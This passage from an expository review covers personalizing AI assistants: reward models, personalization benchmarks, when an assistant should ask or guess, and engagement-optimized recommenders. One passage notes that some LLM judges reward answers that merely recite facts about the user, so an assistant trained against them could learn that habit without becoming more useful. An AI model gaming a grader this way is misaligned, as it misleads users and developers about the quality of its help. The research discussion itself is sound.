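The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen evenly at random, and a model free to give each answer any score. A real reward model has to calculate its scores from the text. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model restricted in this way can rank an answer below one that every rater liked less. Borda count therefore only approximates the rankings developers get.

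A population model can still show where people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues built a version that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. They tested it on a public data set in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without labels to tell them apart. When they trained the model on the helpfulness comparisons alone, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and only 53% for the two combined. A wide range of scores suggests that information about the rater would help, even when nobody has collected any.

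### Differences from a popularity list

A language model's default answer changes with the request, because the reward model scores each answer together with the request. Someone who asks for a hotel room with a cot is probably travelling with a baby, and the language, vocabulary and detail of a request can also reveal a lot about the writer. The default therefore reflects what people who write such a request tend to want. It resembles a separate popularity list for every request, which makes it a much stronger starting point than the popularity baseline of recommender research, such as a list of Lisbon's most popular hotels that is the same for every reader.

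In another respect, the default answer is a weaker population model than a popularity list. The list counts users' own choices, although exposure distorts the count, while the reward model behind the default answer learns from raters, who are mostly different people. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that a few thousand raters can shape the answers that billions of people receive, and that most of the raters behind current data sets are English-speaking, Western and educated. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested reward models on controversial topics and found that their scores matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly. Prompting the models to take a particular group's side did not solve the problem.

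The raters don't fully determine the default either. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", and those built on Llama to words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". The difference appeared even between two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human choices. When the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference was slow to disappear. One-word answers are very different from ordinary use, but the experiment shows that two companies could ask the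 same raters the same questions and still get different defaults if they started from different pretrained models.

### Swapping one user's history for another's

On film data, individual models easily beat the popularity list. A language model's default answer takes the request into account, so it should be harder to improve on. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a personal history adds to it.

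Their main task was to sort news articles into 15 categories. The test had 1,605 articles from 323 users, and for each user the system also had six earlier articles. A small trainable network compressed these six into a few lists of numbers, which it passed to a language model that the researchers left unchanged. To find out whether the system was using information about the person, they replaced the user's history with other histories:

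| History | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% |
| Other users' articles, matched to the user's by category and text | 78.4% |
| None, in a system trained without histories | 77.1% |
| A similar user's | 75.8% |
| None, in a system trained with histories | 74.5% |
| A random user's | 69.2% |

A user's own history added 2.3 points compared with a system trained to work without one. Researchers often take a shortcut and measure the benefit by hiding the history from a system trained to use it. Here that would have given 4.8 points, about twice as much, because a system trained to use a history does worse without one than a system trained to work without it.

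Most of the 10-point gap between a user's own history and a random user's comes from the articles' topics, so the gap is weaker evidence of personalization than its size suggests. When the researchers replaced the six articles with just their category labels, the user's own labels beat a random user's by 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap. Someone whose last six articles were about politics will probably supply another one about politics. A user's own history helped when the new article's category appeared among the six, and slightly reduced accuracy when it didn't. A random history lowered accuracy by 7.9 points compared with the system trained without histories, which was more than the user's own history raised it.

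All 323 users had also appeared in the training data. Romanova and colleagues therefore trained new systems on half the users and tested them on both halves. For users in the training data, their own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For new users the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may have been no advantage. A user's own history had no advantage in either group over other users' articles matched by category and text.

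The system may partly have learned to recognize its users, using a history to identify the user and recall what it learned about them in training. In another test, the researchers paired each user with one similar stranger and always trained the system on the stranger's history instead of the user's own. Accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the user's own history, and it fell to 76.1% when they then supplied the user's real history. Romanova and colleagues note that the system may instead have learned how the stranger's articles relate to the user's, and the test can't rule out either explanation.

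In a small film-tagging trial with only new users, accuracy was 50.0% with the user's own history, 50.1% with a similar user's, 49.6% with a random user's and 45.1% with none. Almost any history seems to have helped, perhaps because it gave the system examples of the task. Part of the drop without a history probably occurred because the system had been trained to use one.

These results are narrow. The benchmark's makers have since dropped the news task, the histories were short, and the language models were small, with at most three billion parameters. The right category also depends mainly on the article rather than on personal taste, so a person's history could add little. Giving the system a different person's history made almost no difference on four other tasks, including predicting product ratings and writing headlines. Liu, Qiu and colleagues used a different method and found that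 history did improve results on tasks of this kind, so the lack of improvement here may be due to how Romanova and colleagues trained their system.

But even on the PRISM conversations, where taste matters more, the best personalized reward model barely beat a shared one.

### What the default misses

Other evidence suggests that the default could be improved a lot. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle or society, each from a different person. Each question came with about five criteria describing what that person wanted from an answer. The researchers had a language model write one answer that met the criteria and another that deliberately avoided them. They then tested whether reward models scored the first answer higher.

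The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the subject, when it had only the question and the two answers. Guessing would have scored 50%. The model scored 98% to 99% when it also had the person's criteria and past questions. Its default therefore scored about halfway between guessing and nearly perfect.

Ma and colleagues attribute the first half to the overlap between personal wishes and common sense. For example, one person with a problem at work wanted advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would expect a good answer to include. General quality may have helped too. Human raters gave the answers that met the criteria 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others 4.3 to 4.6.

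The test result probably overstates how often a default answer disappoints people. The rejected answers were deliberately written to avoid the person's criteria, while an ordinary answer would meet some of them by luck or common sense. The test shows that a general reward model often can't tell a very suitable answer from a very unsuitable one, but it doesn't measure how suitable the usual answer is.

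Past behaviour recovered little of what was missing. Adding a person's earlier questions to the prompt made the reward models less accurate. Ma and colleagues did better by training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of likely criteria. This restored the lost accuracy and often made the reward models somewhat more accurate than they were with no history. The researchers also tested five kinds of reward model trained for the purpose, with and without profiles, and none matched Gemini 3 Flash without a profile. But the trained models were much smaller, and their training data came from another source.

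### The case for training on individual preferences

Gârbacea argues that developers should stop training assistants to please an average user, who may not resemble anyone. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the trained assistant will be direct with everybody. The problem grows with the number of such choices. If people also split 60–40 on formality and length, and the three preferences are independent, only 22% of users would get the style they prefer on all three, and 6% would get it on none.

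Gârbacea calls personalization a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps people with unusual preferences and makes nobody else worse off. But Liu, Qiu and colleagues found that adding a user's history makes some answers worse, so personalization can also hurt the people it is meant to help. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalization on LaMP, the benchmark that includes the news task. Romanova and colleagues found that a gain can shrink by half when the personalized system is compared with one trained to work without a history, which is a reason for caution about such figures.

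The paper answers several objections:

- **Most users are satisfied already.** Gârbacea replies that they have never seen a personalized alternative, and that average satisfaction hides the people whom the default serves badly.
- **Separate models for billions of people would cost too much.** Small sets of add-on weights are cheap by comparison, and one existing system serves thousands of them from a single graphics processor.
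- **Nobody could audit an assistant that behaves differently for everyone.** Gârbacea would allow style, tone, length and technical level to vary, but not factual accuracy or safety. Value-laden subjects fall in between and need safeguards.
- **Preferences are too unstable to learn.** Some are, such as how much detail a person wants on a given day, but Gârbacea considers others, such as expertise, fairly steady.

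The boundary in the third reply limits the proposal considerably. Much of what Gârbacea would personalize freely is presentation, which users can also set with a sentence or two of standing instructions. A detailed individual model is easier to justify where the content of a good answer depends on the person, as in medical or financial advice, but a wrong guess about the person also does more harm there.

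### Personalized answers compared with generic ones

Showing people both kinds of answer can test the reply about satisfied users. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) took facts about real users from the users' past conversations with a chatbot. Three paid raters decided which facts were relevant to a new request. Five language models then answered the request with and without those facts, and the raters compared the two answers without knowing which was which.

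The raters judged 54.6% of the personalized answers to be no better than the generic ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference, the average rating was 3.18. The models received only facts that most of the raters considered relevant, so irrelevant facts can't explain this result. But the raters didn't know the users and had to imagine what each one would like, so the users may have liked some of the personalized answers more than the raters realized.

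Researchers often replace human raters with a language model prompted to grade answers. Zhang and colleagues had the same five models act as judges. All five rated the personalized answers higher than people did, with averages from 3.41 to 4.02, and their ratings correlated with the average human rating at only 0.11 to 0.38. Reward models trained on the human ratings reached only about 0.3.

People don't agree closely on this either. The three raters' scores correlated at about 0.33 with one another, so a fourth person's scores should correlate at roughly 0.44 with the average of the three. The best automatic judges came fairly close to 0.44, and the worst were nearly useless.

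Some judges gave higher scores to answers that mentioned a fact about the user, for instance by starting with "Given your interest in machine learning". Such mentions made little difference to the human raters' scores. Models that wrote these phrases more often also scored them higher as judges, with a correlation of 0.90 across only five models. A developer who relied on one of these judges could train an assistant to recite facts about people without making its answers more useful to them.

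The most direct test is in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), which tested with real users a personalized system for finding and summarizing scientific papers. Four automatic judges had the same information as the users, including the users' own papers, but were no better at predicting which outputs the users would like than a rule that always gives the most common answer.

Other researchers report that automatic judges are very reliable. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of assistants that operate mobile phones, a judge agreed with people on 95.7% of decisions about whether the assistant had met a specific requirement. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 90% of the time on which of two answers better suited a written profile. Ma and colleagues' judge, which had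 each person's criteria, preferred the same answer as their human raters in 97.5% of pairs.

In all three cases, the judge and the human annotators both compared the answers with a written description of what the person wanted or was like. The annotators in the profile study were graduate students reading about someone else. High agreement shows that a language model reads such a description much as other people do, but not that the person described would like the answer.

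The choice of human raters also matters. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with ratings from two groups. The correlations were 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the difference. These ratings were of general quality, and ratings of personal fit would presumably depend even more on the rater.

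### Past behaviour and present wishes

The findings on histories and on criteria may be compatible because they concern different information. Romanova and colleagues measured what a person's past adds to a request, while Ma and colleagues measured what the person's wishes for this particular answer add. Two people who ask the same question can want quite different answers, and their past questions may give little sign of the difference. For example, a traveller's earlier bookings may not show that this time a colleague is coming and they need two rooms on the same floor.

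Another possibility is that histories contain the information but current methods are bad at extracting it. The gains from turning past questions into likely criteria partly support this. Stronger models may also extract more, since most of the individual models in these experiments were small.

One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would recruit people whom the system had never encountered, take a real request from each, and produce four answers: the default, one based on the person's own history, one based on the history of someone with similar interests, and one following criteria the person had written for this request. Each person would then rate the answers without knowing which was which. If people rated answers based on their own history clearly higher than those based on a similar person's, their history would contain individual information that the system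 could use. If they rated those two about the same and the answers following their written criteria much higher, the default would mostly be missing information that the person could have supplied in a sentence.

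## Being told, asking, and acting for someone

Even a simple preference can take a long time to infer from behaviour. Suppose one traveller in five refuses to fly overnight, while the other four take an overnight flight on 30% of the trips that offer one. If an assistant sees only bookings, five daytime choices in a row on such trips raise the chance that this traveller refuses overnight flights from 20% to about 60%. Ten raise it to 90%, but most people would take years to make that many trips. A traveller who tells the assistant "no overnight flights" removes the doubt before the first booking.

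### Descriptions compared with ratings

To find out how much a written description of someone's taste is worth, Sanner, Balog and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders*, asked 153 people to write a short paragraph about the films they liked and to name five favourites. Each person then rated 40 films, half of them drawn at random and half picked by two recommenders. The researchers compared methods that ranked these films from the paragraph, the five titles or both. Their language model was a version of Google's PaLM, and its prompt included three other people's answers as examples. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the films a person rated well come nearer the top:

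| Method | Randomly drawn films | Films not yet seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Popularity list | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Best collaborative filtering method in each column, five titles | 0.644 | 0.577 |
| Language model, five titles | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| Language model, description | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| Language model, both | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The margins of error are 0.03 to 0.04, so the last four rows are effectively tied. A description worked as well as five film titles and was quicker to give. People took a median of 67 seconds to write a description and 174 seconds to name the films. Giving the model both didn't help, and neither did adding what people disliked.

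But neither kind of information helped much beyond popularity. On the randomly drawn films, the popularity list alone achieved about four-fifths of the description-based method's improvement over random order. Some paragraphs contained little information about the writer's tastes. One person wrote that comedies were fun to watch with friends and family, which many people would say about thousands of films.

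PaLM is several generations old, and a current model might get more out of the same paragraph. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies find that recommenders using written profiles match or sometimes beat existing systems, and these recommenders may help most with new users. Their main attraction is that users can read and correct their own profiles.

In an older study of Netflix data, researchers built a recommender that could use 140,000 descriptive features of films. It predicted ratings about as well as collaborative filtering did, but for a new film, as few as ten ratings were more useful than all the descriptive data. This doesn't contradict Sanner and colleagues, because it concerns new films, not new users. Ten ratings give some idea of whether a film is any good, which a list of its cast and genre does not. Likewise, a long and accurate description of a person may omit whatever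 determines their choice.

Demographic facts often have this weakness. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) had a language model estimate people's trade-offs, such as how much a traveller would pay to save an hour. They gave it a description of the task and facts such as the person's age, income and reason for travelling. A statistical model started from these estimates and adjusted them as it observed the person's choices. On seven datasets on choices of things such as trains, cars, beer and credit cards, the first predictions were 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate with these estimates than with no starting information.

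The estimates scored as well as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 other people on a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. On most of the data sets, though, estimates from the task description alone scored almost as well. The facts about each person added little, and the language model was mainly supplying a population model.

A principal could state the trade-off directly. Someone who says an hour is worth 50 euros to them has already answered whether to pay 80 euros to save two hours, and every similar question on later trips. A person can write this local preference in one line, but it works like part of an individual model. A few such statements could replace a lot of history, provided people know their own trade-offs.

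### Interviewing the principal

Few people would think of telling an assistant what an hour is worth to them, so it may have to ask. Researchers call this preference elicitation. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their answers to new questions. The topics were which articles participants would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some answered open questions, some answered yes-or-no questions, and some judged examples GPT-4 invented, such as an article about yoga and mental health. Others wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.

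The study had 388 participants, spread across the topics and methods. Interviews led to better final predictions than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Interviews using yes-or-no questions did better than writing on all three topics, although the difference on the ethics of theft could be due to chance. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so. They disagreed on the test questions about as much as a 77–23 split would produce, so there were individual differences to learn.

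GPT-4 was following a simple prompt in that study, but developers can also train a model to choose better questions. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes how the researchers did this for image generation. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewrote the rest as a short request. A simulated user who had the full description answered the assistant's questions, and the assistant earned a reward for each hidden detail it recovered. The researchers tested the trained model with 76 people in 456 sessions. It helped people match a reference image significantly better than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time.

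They give the example of a request for a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably more useful. To choose a question, the assistant therefore needs some idea of what the person is trying to achieve, which it can get from general knowledge of catalogues.

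### A rule for asking or guessing

Every question takes some of the principal's time and attention. Let *p* be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *C* the cost of the interruption. If the answer would reliably prevent the mistake, the assistant should ask when

$$p \times L > C$$

Here is the calculation for two errands, with invented numbers:

| | Restaurant table | Non-refundable ticket |
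|---|---|---|
| Best guess | Italian food | Return on Friday |
| Chance that it is wrong | 30% | 10% |
| Loss if it is wrong | €3 | €180 |
| Expected loss from guessing | €0.90 | €18 |
| Cost of asking | €2 | €2 |
| What to do | Book | Ask |

The loss from choosing the wrong restaurant is small because the principal would only have enjoyed another place slightly more. The assistant is three times as likely to be wrong about the food as about the return date, yet it should ask only about the date. With these costs, it should ask about the restaurant only if its guess is more than 67% likely to be wrong, and about the ticket if its guess is more than 1.1% likely to be wrong. If a guest had a severe nut allergy, *L* for the restaurant would be far higher than three euros, and so the threshold for asking would be much lower.

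Answers don't always prevent mistakes, so Pranav M R and colleagues use a more general formula for the value of a question:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\left[\max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y) \mid \text{answer}]\right] - \max_y \mathbb{E}[U(y)]$$

Here *U*(*y*) is how well outcome *y* suits the principal. The first term is the average result if the assistant hears the answer and then does whatever looks best. The second is the result of doing what looks best now. With two options and a reliable answer, the difference equals *p* × *L*. If no possible answer would change what the assistant does, asking has no value, however uncertain the answer is. A traveller may be equally likely to prefer the left or the right side of the plane, but if the only free seats are on the left, there is no point in asking.

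*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates this value each time it chooses between asking and acting. A language model lists several things the principal might want, simulates the answer the principal would give in each case, and scores the action that would follow. In simulated cooking tasks where each user had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, the assistant satisfied about 50% of these preferences, and 56% to 59% when its prompt also described other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

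They also compared their rule with one that chooses whichever question reduces uncertainty most. On ambiguous factual questions, rules of that kind led to similarly accurate answers but took 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The uncertainty score for questions to new users, which favoured the divisive comedy, has the same limitation. It suits a recommender built to learn someone's general taste, but an assistant running one errand needs only the information that affects that errand.

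The rule works only if the assistant estimates its own chance of error realistically. Suppose it puts the chance of a wrong return date at 1% when the true figure is 10%. It will calculate an expected loss of €1.80, decide not to ask a €2 question, and lose €18 on average. Language models may well be overconfident in this way. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked their language model for a plausible range around each trade-off, they had to widen the ranges about sixteenfold to make them usable.

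### How often assistants ask

*iPrefBench* measures whether assistants that operate a phone ask the user when they need to. Each of its 130 tasks leaves out some details. The assistant can infer some of these, such as which restaurant the user usually books, from a log of 3,051 past events. It has to ask the simulated user for the others, such as how many people are coming tomorrow. Claude Opus 5, the best of the seven models tested, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got every detail right in only 47.7% of the tasks.

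Opus 5 made 76% of the decisions correctly when the answer was in the log and 51% when only the user had it. The tasks averaged 0.89 details that required a question, but the models asked between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. Even Opus 5 obtained only 44% of the information it needed from the user. Sometimes a model noticed that a detail was missing and guessed anyway. In other cases it overlooked the choice altogether, for instance by booking a round trip on the dates the app had already filled in, and a rule for when to ask can't help if the model doesn't notice that there is a choice.

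The researchers then told two of the models to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 obtained 85% of the necessary information, up from 26%, and its success rate rose from 39% to 54%. But more than half of the things it now asked for were unnecessary.

Guessing probably does less harm in ordinary use than these results suggest. The benchmark's designers chose answers that differed from the apps' default settings where they could, so that a guess would rarely succeed. All the tasks also involve the same fictional person, and newer models have come out since. Training can also improve an agent's decision about whether to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions, and on a mixture of vague and complete ones it decided correctly whether to ask 84% of the time. More reasoning may not be enough by itself. Nguyen-Hien and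 colleagues found that general-purpose reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer.

The phone tests also show that a fuller individual model can make an assistant better at predicting a user's habits but worse at finding out what is different this time. With no history, the small model Qwen 3.8-27B made 35% of the inferable decisions correctly. With the 50 most relevant events it made 63% correctly, and the full log brought no further improvement. More history hardly improved decisions that depended on the user's answer. It also made the model ask less, and the share of necessary information it obtained from the user fell from 34% to 21%.

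### What people leave out or get wrong

Asking and instructing both depend on people knowing what they want and saying it. Guan and colleagues describe stated preferences as precise but scarce, because people may be reluctant to state them, unable to put them into words or unaware of them.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their queries to research agents, which search the literature and write reports. They collected two weeks of conversations from three junior researchers and found 203 cases in which someone rewrote a query after seeing an answer. In 176 of these, the final query included information missing from the first. The first query lacked limits such as a period or place in 45% of the 176 cases, precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as wanting a comparison, in 33%.

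When the researchers removed such details from test queries, three agents wrote reports that were significantly worse at meeting the original need. The agents rarely asked for the missing details and relied more on what their models had learned in training, in effect falling back on a population model. The citations were about as accurate as before, so a reader would see a well-sourced report with no obvious sign that it answered a slightly different question.

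Many omissions are harmless because the default already allows for them. Travellers don't bother to say that they would rather not land in the middle of the night, for example. Omissions cause trouble when one person takes for granted something that most people don't. Someone who has been vegetarian for 20 years may forget to mention it when asking for a restaurant. An individual model can help here, but so can a standing instruction that the person wrote once.

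People also state preferences that they abandon when they see a real case. One participant in Li and colleagues' study wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one ending in ".edu". On that topic, predictions based on people's written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about those people, though the difference may have been due to chance. Showing people examples can reveal such exceptions before they matter.

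Sanner and colleagues describe another gap, between what people aspire to and what they do. People subscribe to some podcasts but listen to others, or intend to eat healthily and then don't. It isn't obvious whether an assistant should follow the aspiration or the behaviour. A system that predicts behaviour would order chips for someone who usually orders them. But if that person has asked for help with eating better, they have given an instruction, and their past orders are no reason to ignore it.

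Preferences also change. In one of the phone benchmark's scenarios, a user who had mostly chosen window seats has recently switched to the aisle. The models did worse than usual on tasks like this, and on tasks where an instruction contradicted an old habit, such as when someone who normally takes the cheapest car asks for a premium one. These results are tentative because there were only 10 tasks of the first kind and 11 of the second.

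A clear and current preference helps only if the assistant applies it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested whether models do so, using 3,000 pairs of a preference and a related question on 20 everyday topics. Models often failed to apply the preference when a long conversation separated it from the question. They followed preferences better when the user had stated several, even if some conflicted.

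*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that the problem persisted in later models, including the GPT-5 series. Performance fell as the conversation grew from about 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. Even at the same length, it fell further when the researchers moved unrelated conversations so that they came between the preference and the question. A preference that the user mentioned once, months ago, is easily lost, but sending a short list of standing instructions with every request should avoid much of this.

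### Acting instead of offering a list

When an assistant acts on its best guess, the user can't choose something else, so the same model of what people want produces more errors, and each one does more harm.

Suppose a population model ranks the hotels in Lisbon, and a traveller's favourite has a 50% chance of being first, a 25% chance of being second and a 15% chance of being third. A website that shows the top three includes the favourite 90% of the time. Otherwise the traveller scrolls on, losing perhaps €1 worth of time. An assistant that makes a non-refundable booking at the top hotel is wrong half the time. If a wrong hotel is worth €60 less to the traveller than the favourite, the expected loss is €30 with the assistant and 10 cents with the list, because the assistant is wrong five times as often and each mistake loses the traveller 60 times as much.

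This is the main argument for a full model of the principal. If personal data raised the chance of a correct first guess from 50% to 70%, the assistant's expected loss would fall by €12. The website would gain almost nothing, because its list is already good enough. Results from recommenders may therefore understate how much an assistant that acts for someone would gain from knowing them well.

The assistant can also show the traveller the three hotels and ask. If choosing takes €2 worth of attention, the total cost is about €2.10, far less than the €18 loss that would remain with the better model. Guessing would be cheaper only if the assistant were right more than about 96% of the time. The best phone assistant made 76% of decisions correctly even when the answer was in the user's history. So for expensive choices, delegation is a stronger reason to ask than to build a full model.

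A three-day trip might involve 40 small choices, such as which café to suggest or how early to order a taxi. If a wrong guess costs €3 and the population model is wrong 30% of the time, guessing costs €36 over the trip, while asking about everything would cost €80. An individual model that is wrong 20% of the time would cut the loss to €24, saving €12 even though no single question would have been worth asking. A few standing instructions, such as "I'd rather walk than wait", could bring some of the same benefit if they covered many of the choices.

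A broad individual model is also useful when the principal can't answer, such as when they are asleep while the last cheap seats are selling. It can also help an assistant notice that there is a choice to make. Past trips might show that a traveller often stays on to see a cousin, which is a good reason to ask about the return date but not to assume it.

An assistant can also act in a way that the principal can reverse. In one version of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' test, simulated users could correct the assistant's answers. The assistant then asked fewer questions, because acting and waiting for a correction was often just as good. In the ticket example, if the principal couldn't be reached, a fully refundable fare that costs €15 more would be better than an €18 expected loss. Reversible actions make a population model's mistakes less harmful without requiring more data about the person.

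A mistake can be reversed only if the principal notices it in time. Someone who receives a confirmed booking instead of a list of options may never learn that a better hotel was available, so their silence is much weaker evidence of satisfaction than a choice from a list. An assistant can make mistakes easier to catch by stating what it assumed, for instance that the traveller wanted to be near the venue and return on Friday. The principal can read that in a few seconds and correct it in a few words.

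## What engagement measures and what happens when it is optimized

Few people report a poor recommendation, even when they notice it. Companies therefore judge their recommenders mainly by engagement, which is measured use such as clicks, viewing time, replies, shares and return visits. An individual model can predict this behaviour very accurately and still serve a person badly if the behaviour is a poor guide to what that person wants.

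### From ratings to behaviour

Behaviour replaced ratings largely because there is so much more of it. Everyone who opens an app produces behaviour, and the company doesn't have to ask for it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with people from seven large platforms. It reports that on most platforms, only a few per cent of users ever use controls such as "see less like this", apart from the follow button. A Facebook analysis found that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones.

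In 2012, as Cunningham and colleagues note, YouTube began optimizing for watch time as well as clicks. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more people kept coming back. A click mostly shows that a title was tempting, while watch time also gives some idea of whether the video was any good. Workshop participants had seen similar patterns elsewhere. Actions that take time or effort, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, tended to matter more for keeping users than quick ones did.

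### How a ranking score is built

For each post that a platform could show, software predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i) = \sum_a w_a \, P(\text{user } u \text{ takes action } a \text{ on item } i)$$

The term for viewing time is a weight per second multiplied by the expected number of seconds. Posts with the highest scores go to the top. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), a sum of this kind makes up most of the ranking formula on most platforms.

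In spring 2023, Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its recommendation algorithm's weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Originally, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply was worth 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Twitter soon changed the weights to 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*.

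Halving the weight for replies can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose the software makes these predictions for one user, leaving out all other actions:

| | Provocative political claim | Map of new cycle routes |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 4% | 30% |
| Chance of a retweet | 1% | 8% |
| Chance of a reply | 2% | 1% |
| Score if a reply counts 27 | **0.57** | 0.50 |
| Score if a reply counts 13.5 | 0.30 | **0.37** |

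The user and the predictions are the same in both cases. The probabilities come from an individual model, while the weights are the company's decision about which actions count as success. More data about the user would make the probabilities more accurate but could not correct badly chosen weights. Companies find the weights hard to set even for their own purposes. Cunningham and colleagues report that there is no agreed method for finding the weights that keep the most users in the long term, because experiments large and long enough to compare many combinations are impractical.

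X, formerly Twitter, released much more of its code in August 2026, including the weights, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about that code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability of an action, not the number of people who have already taken it, which is a common misreading. Rare actions have large weights partly because their small probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score.

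X keeps changing the weights. Mick reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December 2026 a like counted 0.708 and a tap on "not interested" counted −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. X had also begun labelling posts that push people to reply, so that predicted replies to those posts would no longer count, though Mick could not confirm that this change was live. Presumably people had learned to write posts that earned the points for replies.

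### When more use means less benefit

A party host who looks only at a nearly empty bowl of potato chips can't tell whether the guest who ate them wants more or hopes the host will move the bowl. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model of someone looking through a stream of items, such as videos. The person has both impulsive preferences about the next item and considered preferences about how to spend their time. The company in the model wants only to benefit its users, but it can observe only how long they stay.

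While the person's considered interest lasts, each item is worth *v* to them. It also costs *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each item there is a chance *q* that the interest continues, so the expected number of items they want is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). After that they would like to leave, but each item has a chance *p* of drawing them on to the next. This adds *p* + *p*² + … = *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted items, which cost *W* each and are worth nothing. The totals are

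$$\text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

Every item adds one to the session length. An item the person wants adds *v* − *W* to the benefit, while an item they merely fail to resist subtracts *W*. Here are five kinds of content, with *W* set to 1:

| Content | *v* | *q* | *p* | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
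| Starting point | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Hard to resist | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| Very hard to resist | 3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

All four changes lengthen the visit, so a company that measured only session length would count them all as improvements, even though only content that stays interesting for longer leaves the person better off.

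If *p* rises above about 0.91, the net benefit of an average visit falls below zero and, by assumption, the person stops coming. Engagement peaks just before that, at 15 items, when the net benefit is zero. The company would see use climb steadily until people who had been spending hours on the service suddenly quit.

Padding reduces the benefit even when people don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. They prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most beneficial content only by being harder to resist, or by holding people's interest for longer while giving them less per item.

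More engagement means more benefit under some conditions. If no content is very hard to resist and all items are worth about the same, maximizing engagement gives people nearly the best result available. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this case to refilling a bowl of salad. A company should not remove everything that is hard to resist, because such content may also be more valuable.

The model leaves out some of the worst cases, where people keep returning to something that does them more harm than good. It assumes that people know what an average visit is worth to them and stay away when that value is negative. It also treats considered preferences as the real ones, which is a value judgement. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos and later feels guilty about it may have been right to watch them.

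### The same fault in an individual model

This problem can arise with both population and individual models. A list of the most-watched videos would favour ones that are hard to resist, and so would a personalized feed ranked by predicted viewing time. But more accurate personalization can make the problem worse, because people have different weaknesses. Kleinberg and colleagues note that some people can't stop eating nuts, while others have no trouble stopping.

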